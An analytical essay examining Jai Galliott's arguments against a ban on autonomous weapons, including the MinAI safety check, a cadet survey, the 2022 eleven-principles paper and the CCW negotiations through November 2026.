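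To turn MinAI into an argument against a ban, Galliott and Scholz would have needed to compare two weapons that both have the check, one whose targets people choose and one that chooses its own. If the autonomous weapon did better, a ban would lead to more deaths. They did not make this comparison, and their reasons for distrusting the ethical governor suggest they would have preferred the weapon whose targets people choose. MinAI would also do little to make the autonomous weapon safe, because most civilians carry no protective symbol. Caldwell gave the example of a child who picks up a gun in a war zone.

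Their comparison with landmines has a similar flaw. They complained that disarmament campaigners disdain technical solutions, and noted that the United States stayed out of the Ottawa treaty and turned to mines that deactivate themselves after a set time. Governments had to choose between those mines and the treaty, which forbids anti-personnel mines even if they deactivate themselves. But a government can adopt MinAI and also support a ban on autonomous weapons.

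A ban might still make research on MinAI harder. Software that recognises ambulances can probably learn to recognise tanks, and inspectors might struggle to distinguish a missile that avoids certain objects from one that targets them. Governments could address this by explicitly exempting protective uses. But the similarity should also worry supporters of a ban, because an army that fits its missiles with MinAI has already installed much of what an autonomous weapon needs.

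### The 2019 research programme

In March 2019 Galliott and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, began a five-year study of how to build ethics and law into autonomous military systems. The university's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) called it the world's biggest investment in understanding the social dimension of military robotics. The study had A$9 million in funding. Defence provided over A$5 million through Trusted Autonomous Systems, the centre where Scholz was chief scientist, and the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra contributed A$3.5 million.

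Galliott and Liivoja planned to survey military personnel and to bring ethicists and lawyers together with engineers while weapons were still being designed. One question was whether a targeting screen should show a percentage or a green box, since soldiers may shoot at whatever the software suggests. Another was whether AI could recognise ambulances and hospitals and alert soldiers to them, much as in the MinAI proposal. The programme also went beyond preventing attacks. Computerworld described a tank that could pick out a "person with weapon" and aim a gun at them, and Galliott said that with robots in autonomous or semi-autonomous mode the human would be "very distant from any effect". Ban supporters had more reason to object to this work than to MinAI.

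Galliott justified the work partly by predicting that a ban was "never going to occur" and arguing that it was therefore better to help the people developing the technology. The prediction has held so far, but it does not show that states would be wrong to agree to a ban. He also expected a "better humanitarian outcome" and said that eliminating even some lethal accidents would be good. Liivoja thought autonomous systems might sometimes be more reliable than human decision-makers and so save lives.

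The claim that AI could make war more humane is plausible for accidents in which somebody fails to notice a hospital or a train. The number of lives AI would save depends on how often such accidents happen, and Galliott and Scholz gave examples but did not estimate their frequency. Noel Sharkey of ICRAC, whom Caldwell quoted, considered armed autonomous robots "a step too far in the dehumanization of warfare". His objection is to machines that decide to kill, so it does not apply to a check that only prevents killing.

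Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign, said the group was "shocked" by the programme and called it "doomed". She thought the government was assuming that engineers could program ethics and the laws of war into machines, which many AI experts believed would never be possible. Her doubt is reasonable when applied to Arkin's governor, but a machine does not need to understand the laws of war to recognise a red cross.

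Walsh was "severely disappointed" that UNSW was spending so much on this part of the problem. He repeated the open letter's warning about the black market and added that autonomous weapons would carry out any order, "however evil it was", including an order to kill all children. MinAI would not prevent this, because anyone planning a massacre would remove the check or buy a weapon without it. Walsh had found the same gap in Galliott's 2015 article.

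Caldwell had a political objection. The Australian government argued that a ban was premature because engineers might be able to program ethics into weapons, and she thought the research programme helped to explain why the government kept "the door open". She wrote that many of the concerns about autonomous weapons would remain even if the research succeeded.

Galliott dismissed the backlash as coming from "a very small subset of people who are absolute pacifist peaceniks". He said it was easy to criticise and do nothing, and sometimes more courageous to get involved. His description doesn't fit Walsh, who had accepted defensive autonomous weapons in 2015, and his reply doesn't address Walsh's point about the black market. Opposition to the weapons themselves also extended beyond a few pacifists. In an Ipsos poll from December 2018, 59% of Australians opposed lethal autonomous weapons and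 15% supported them. Galliott continued to work on design, and *Taming the Killer Robot*, which he wrote with Cappuccio and Wyatt, later proposed eleven ethical principles for military AI.

### What officer cadets thought

In early 2019 Galliott's group also surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all of them aged 18 to 24. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reported how willing the trainees were to deploy in a team with potentially lethal robots. The survey described four robots with increasing autonomy.

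| What the robot can do | How the cadets answered |
|---|---|
| Needs a human operator to control every function | 3.3% unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
| Performs some preprogrammed functions by itself, under human control | 6% unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
| Uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight | 51.7% willing or somewhat willing |
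| Creates and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling: 41.9% of Navy, 48.2% of Army and 50% of Air Force cadets |

Galliott and Wyatt concluded that "a significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons, by which they meant the fourth robot. The Canberra Times repeated the claim. But no service had more than 50% unwilling, so there cannot have been a majority overall. Weighting the services by their share of the respondents (45% Army, 33% Air Force and 22% Navy) shows that about 47% of the whole group were unwilling.

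The undecided cadets may explain the discrepancy. When discussing Army cadets and the third robot, Galliott and Wyatt combined the unsure with the unwilling and reported that almost 52% had "expressed discomfort". Counting the fourth robot's results the same way would probably produce a majority, but a majority who were unsure or unwilling is a weaker finding than a majority who would refuse.

The description of the fourth robot matters more for the debate about a ban. That robot sets its own tasks anywhere in the world, which is far more than a weapon must do to count as autonomous. The third robot, which Galliott and Wyatt classed as semi-autonomous, is closer to what the Campaign wanted to ban because it decides how to use force without direct oversight. A slim majority of the cadets were at least somewhat willing to deploy with it.

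But the survey did not ask about a treaty. A cadet might distrust a weapon but want Australia to be free to develop it, or be willing to serve beside one but prefer that no country had it. The respondents were also trainees from one country, judging hypothetical weapons. Wording can change such answers considerably. Galliott and Wyatt cited an American study in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and working better than remote-controlled ones.

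The survey gives better evidence about trust. Over 86% of the cadets rated accurate targeting as an important concern, and 83% said the same of safety. Among the concerns most relevant to a ban, loss of human control came next at 75.5%, followed by accountability at 59.4%. Galliott and Wyatt warned that soldiers who do not trust a robot are likely to leave it behind, regardless of doctrine. That weakens Galliott's 2016 argument that a ban would deprive advanced states of valuable weapons, at least until their troops are willing to use them. He and Wyatt recommended training to get officers used to the machines. In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, another chapter based on the survey, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) found the cadets open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions", but warned that such systems could erode soldiers' moral skills.

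Between 83% and 89% of the cadets considered it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to civilians, Australian personnel or allies. Fewer than 12% thought the same about harm to enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt called this a warning sign and recommended more ethics training. This finding also supports including MinAI's check for surrender, which would protect enemy soldiers who had surrendered even if the commanding officer had not considered them.

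## The 2022 argument that a ban would backfire

Galliott called bans useless in 2015, and in 2016 he feared that new rules would handicap advanced states. By 2022 he was arguing that a ban would cause the uncontrolled spread of autonomous weapons that its supporters wanted to prevent. He made this argument in *Taming the Killer Robot*, written with Massimiliano Cappuccio, a philosopher at UNSW, and Austin Wyatt, his co-author on the cadet survey. The paper appeared in a US Air Force journal while Galliott and Wyatt were working for the Australian Department of Defence. It is the fullest statement of his case and includes a detailed alternative to a ban, which his earlier articles lacked.

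### The assumption behind a ban

Galliott and colleagues argued that a complete ban makes sense only if armed forces can never regulate themselves. They reached this conclusion by elimination, using an open letter that AI experts sent to the CCW in 2017 as their example. They saw two worries behind the letter: that relying on machines might erode soldiers' moral skills and dull commanders' sense of the human cost of war, and that AI might never be accurate enough to spare civilians or use proportionate force.

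They considered both worries reasonable but thought technical limits could not be the decisive reason for a ban, because nobody cites such limits to demand an unconditional ban on self-driving cars. The signatories also had not denied that suitable rules could exist in principle. The only reason left was a belief that armed forces were unready or unwilling to make and enforce such rules.

This account of the case for a ban is unfair. Someone can support a ban without thinking that self-regulation will always fail, as long as they think a treaty would restrain states more reliably. The comparison with cars helps the case for a ban, since carmakers do not have the final word on whether their cars may use public roads, whereas each state approves its own weapons.

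Other arguments for a ban do not depend on distrust. SafeGround, the group that coordinates the Campaign in Australia, calls handing life-and-death decisions to machines "a moral red line" in *Australia and Autonomous Weapons 2025* (2025). An army that followed every rule would still cross that line, and after an unlawful killing it might find that no individual was to blame. The arms-race argument concerns what rival states and armed groups would do with the weapons, which careful testing by democracies cannot control. Galliott and colleagues discussed dignity and responsibility elsewhere in the paper, but said little about the arms race beyond predicting that a ban would increase proliferation.

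They defended the armed forces of democratic countries by arguing that these forces test new equipment thoroughly because they need it to work. They cited a Pentagon planning document and a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. That need is a real motive to test for faults that might lose a battle or make a weapon hit its own side, but a weaker one to test for errors that harm only foreign civilians.

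Governments can also change their priorities. The US military AI strategy of January 2026 put more emphasis on speed and lethality and ordered the removal of barriers to rapid deployment, according to The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026). The Pentagon may still test its weapons, but Galliott and colleagues built on its 2020 ethical principles and offered little reason to expect such commitments to last.

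### Four flaws in a ban

Galliott and colleagues argued that a ban had four flaws. The first was ethical, that a ban would make war crueller by delaying weapons that could be more selective and accurate. They cited earlier work by Arkin, Scholz and Galliott himself, who argued that the technology could reduce casualties but did not measure how many lives it had saved. They also relied on the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who wrote a chapter in a 2021 book that Galliott co-edited. MacIntosh imagined someone activating a robot to save a village from invaders who would inflict great indignity on it, and a drone killing a murderer whom nobody could otherwise reach. He concluded that a rightful killing must be governed by morality but need not be directly controlled by a human.

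MacIntosh's examples are a good reply to the claim that killing by machine is always an indignity. They are weaker support for letting states use such machines generally, since a remotely piloted drone could also reach the murderer. A ban supporter can welcome more accurate weapons as long as people choose the targets. But such a supporter is likely to be alarmed that the paper lists among the benefits the "distribution of responsibility and guilt" that an impersonal lethal system guarantees. The family of a civilian killed by mistake could see this as presenting the responsibility gap as an advantage.

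The methodological flaw is that if states presume military AI is untrustworthy and prohibit work on it, scientists cannot collect the data to test that presumption. Galliott and colleagues thought civilian AI would suffer too, since it has many of the same risks. Their main evidence was a 2021 study by Daniel Trusilo and Thomas Burri, from which they concluded that roboticists who support a ban often do not realise how easily their own inventions could be used in war.

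But the Campaign wanted only a narrow ban on research, so if civilian and military systems are so similar, much of the research could continue. Engineers could still measure, for example, how often software mistakes an ambulance for a truck. The objection has some force for complete weapons, because engineers would find it harder to learn how one behaves when an enemy is jamming and deceiving it.

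Galliott and colleagues argued that a ban has a communicative, or political, flaw because nobody can define the banned weapons precisely enough to enforce it. States agree roughly on what an autonomous weapon is but not on the technical details, so a ban would cover either all autonomous technology or none. An arbiter could not verify that a weapon was autonomous without detailed access to it, which armed forces would be reluctant to grant. Governments and private militias might then develop the weapons in secret or disguise them as civilian products. The dispute would also delay agreement on practical matters, such as how to stop two countries' autonomous weapons from triggering each other and escalating a conflict.

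The warnings about cheating and secrecy came from Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who had compared the strategies of disarmament campaigns. Sauer had posted ICRAC's call to scientists in 2012, so the warnings did not come from opponents of the movement. They are also hard to dismiss, because a software update can make a remotely piloted quadcopter autonomous, and an inspector could not tell the difference from outside.

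Regulation faces the same difficulty, because anyone certifying an autonomous weapon has to know what counts as one and must examine its software. Galliott and colleagues were able to define the weapons in their opening paragraph, as machines designed to search for, select and engage targets independently, and to write eleven principles for them. Regulation does have a real advantage, since states would have less reason to hide a legal weapon. But secrecy also limits a state that violates a ban, because it cannot advertise the weapon, export it openly or train a whole army to use it. Even if a ban only led states to develop the weapons in secret, it could still prevent much of the mass production that the 2015 open letter's signatories feared.

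The last flaw, which they called one of governance or motivation, is that a ban would leave the development of these weapons to the least scrupulous suppliers. Contractors working for democratic states have legal duties and commercial reasons to build trustworthy systems, while suppliers to rogue militias may feel no such obligation. As evidence, Galliott and colleagues pointed to industry's work on trust marks and on tests of how autonomous a weapon is. This work shows that some contractors take the problem seriously, but not that a ban would produce more rogue suppliers.

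Militias have few scruples with or without a treaty, but supporters of a ban hope a treaty would at least stop militias from buying finished weapons. Galliott and colleagues themselves observed that terrorist groups could already afford the cheapest and least safe models. Their argument is more persuasive about hostile states, which have factories to build the weapons and would face opponents that had given them up.

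### Eleven principles

Instead of a ban, Galliott and his colleagues proposed principles that armed forces would apply from the start of a weapon's design onwards. Under these principles, military AI should be socially accepted, compliant with national law, interoperable with allies' systems, explainable, under human control, certified as safe, ethical by design, free of unjust bias, good for the soldiers who work with it, sensitive to the environment and ready for malfunctions. They thought a group of like-minded armed forces, such as those of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, would probably adopt the principles first.

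They based the list on the Pentagon's five principles and on civilian codes, because self-driving cars and military robots share problems such as biased data and unpredictable behaviour. Two of the civilian codes fit badly with the argument against a ban. Google's code listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The Future of Life Institute's code had a principle about an AI arms race, a subject that none of the eleven items on the list deals with.

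The principle on human control is a more careful version of Galliott's 2016 claim that people are in control even when they are absent. People control the weapon through the law of armed conflict, targeting doctrine and weapons reviews, though not necessarily by being in or on the loop when it kills. It must always be possible to judge whether the decision to use the weapon was moral and legal, and everyone involved in deploying and operating it is accountable for their own part. The principle improves on the earlier claim by requiring a traceable chain of responsibility. But it doesn't limit how long or where a weapon may search for targets, and those limits matter most to many supporters of meaningful human control.

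To make the chain traceable, the principle of explainability requires a record of the system's reliability, a way to understand its past behaviour and predict what it will do, and a log of human input, including training data. A weapon whose next action nobody can predict would not meet this requirement. Yet under the principle on human control, Galliott and colleagues treated AI's opacity as a calculated risk for which commanders and developers are "to some extent accountable". They did not explain how much unpredictability a commander may accept.

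Certification would work as it does for civilian electronics, with inspectors checking weapons against an expected standard. Galliott and colleagues preferred international standards, set by a body such as the United Nations or under international law. Their second choice was joint standards among allies. This proposal goes well beyond the "local regulatory action" of 2016. It would give outsiders some say over a country's weapons, provided that outsiders carry out inspections too, and not only the armed forces that own the weapons.

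The malfunction principle addresses accidents such as one in 2007, when an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise in South Africa. Galliott and colleagues considered it more important for a weapon to fail safely than never to fail. They suggested a way to cut off the firing mechanism, an automatic shutdown when the system detects a known fault, and a remote or manual switch.

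The remote switch would often be unavailable when it was most needed. Deane-Peter Baker, an ethics professor at UNSW, told Powell in *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban* that an armed force with a reliable link to a weapon might as well pilot it remotely. Armed forces want autonomy largely for places where the link fails. A weapon that went wrong there in a way its designers had not foreseen would not receive an order to stop or detect that it should.

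Galliott and colleagues illustrated the principles with MinAI, the check that cancels a strike on protected people or objects. They described it as an architecture for autonomous weapons, but in their example it cancels an attack that a human has ordered, so the example cannot show that weapons which choose their own targets would meet the principles.

### Who would enforce the principles

Galliott and colleagues acknowledged that the principles in ethical codes can be vague or conflict with each other, that companies can use them for "ethics washing", and that it is often unclear who has the authority to enforce them. To address these problems, they proposed a group of independent experts, who would typically work with classified material and publish heavily redacted reports.

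They cited Google's AI ethics board as evidence that experts can influence powerful organisations. Google dissolved the board after little more than a week because of a public row over its members. This shows that publicity can embarrass a company, but the board never enforced anything. Publicity would also put less pressure on an armed force whose failures are classified. The paper does not give the experts power to stop a weapon from entering service, or explain what would happen to a government that ignored them.

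Galliott and colleagues judged a ban more strictly than their own principles. They objected that cheats could evade a ban and that arbiters could not inspect the weapons, but their principles have the same weaknesses and no penalties. Parts of the paper suggest that they wanted binding international standards with inspections, which would require an agreement between states much like the treaties now under discussion.

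### A treaty that prohibits some weapons and regulates others

In their 2022 paper, Galliott and colleagues accused ban supporters of presenting a false choice between halting all autonomous weapons and ignoring their risks. But the ICRC had recommended a combination of prohibitions and regulations more than a year earlier, in May 2021. SafeGround sets out the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' version of this approach.

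Under that proposal, states would accept a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. They would also prohibit any whose users cannot limit where and how long the weapons operate, or cannot understand and predict what will trigger an attack. Other autonomous weapons would be legal, subject to rules on decision-making, technology and operations.

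Such a treaty avoids much of the paper's criticism. It does not apply one moral judgement to every use of AI in war, and a ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain in service. It also overlaps with the eleven principles, since a weapon with unpredictable triggers should fail the explainability test too. The main disagreement is about weapons that target people. SafeGround would prohibit them even if they were predictable and accurate, because they turn people into data for a machine to sort and attack. Galliott and colleagues would allow them if they met the principles. Inspecting software remains a problem under either approach.

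### The talks up to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly as well as the CCW. The Assembly adopted resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and held informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026, so the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 became the main test of whether states would start negotiating one.

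The chair proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

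Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how states cut back the text on the last night. The states that wanted a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

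The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the result as "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. States now have a mandate to draft something by 2028, but Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules.

Galliott's prediction that the CCW would not produce a ban has held, but not because of the vague definitions and difficulty of inspection that the 2022 paper cited. The mandate failed because Russia refused to "negotiate" even after the treaty's supporters had stopped insisting that the result be binding. This is also evidence against the claim that the demand for a ban holds up regulation. That claim would be stronger if Russia and the United States had offered binding rules short of a ban and the treaty's supporters had rejected them.

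Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now calls itself, pointed out in August that a majority of the CCW's members, 65 or more, can get around the veto by convening a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention. Going by the November count, there might be enough votes, although a state that supports a treaty may not want one without the major powers. A treaty negotiated this way would probably begin without Russia and the United States, and the objection that a ban leaves the field to the unscrupulous would then be at its strongest.

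### Australia's position

Australia has opposed moving the talks elsewhere. In *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), from the Australian Mission to the United Nations, Australia joined twenty other countries in warning that a process outside the CCW's expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They argued that the group had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise and the best chance of an outcome every state could accept. SafeGround had already complained that a handful of states abuse the consensus rule there, and the November 2026 conference bore this out.

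Australia also holds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It is spending $1.7 billion on Ghost Shark, an autonomous submarine, and more than $2 billion on Ghost Bat, an autonomous aircraft that shot down a target drone with a missile in a trial. Powell reports that both can carry out strikes. The Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, which funded Galliott's research programme, has since closed.

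In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence adopted a policy close to what Galliott had long recommended. Its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) covers AI from research to decommissioning. AI must be lawful, explainable and reliable, individuals must remain accountable for its use, and controls must be proportionate to the risk. The policy also requires Article 36 reviews of AI in weapons, which few states have committed to, according to The Conversation. However, it gives no detail on how Defence will test military AI, and little on who will monitor compliance.

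The Australian policy is evidence against the paper's claim that the campaign for a ban discourages armed forces from developing ethical standards. The Pentagon adopted its principles in 2020 and Australia followed in 2026, both while the campaign was active. But the policy leaves Defence largely responsible for supervising itself, which is the weakness ban supporters expect of self-regulation.

### The war in Ukraine

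No ban is in force, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would backfire, but recent conflicts show that the weapons can spread without one. Both sides in Ukraine have reportedly used loitering munitions with some autonomous functions. These weapons circle over an area until their sensors find a target. The Straits Times reports that armed forces have used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In the same article, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute cites media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

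Galliott and colleagues predicted that a ban would lead to uncontrolled proliferation, but some proliferation is already under way while states rely on existing law and their own policies. A ban might still make it worse, for example by driving developers into secrecy. To show this, they would need to compare the likely spread under a ban with the current spread, but the paper does not include that comparison.

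Ukraine also offers the best support for their warning about the unscrupulous. If Ukraine had joined a ban and Russia had not, Ukraine would have had to choose between breaking the treaty and fighting without weapons that Russia could use. A treaty limited to weapons that target people would ease this choice, because Ukraine could still use autonomous weapons against drones and, within the rules, against vehicles. But Ukraine would still be at a disadvantage if Russia used autonomous weapons to target Ukrainian soldiers.
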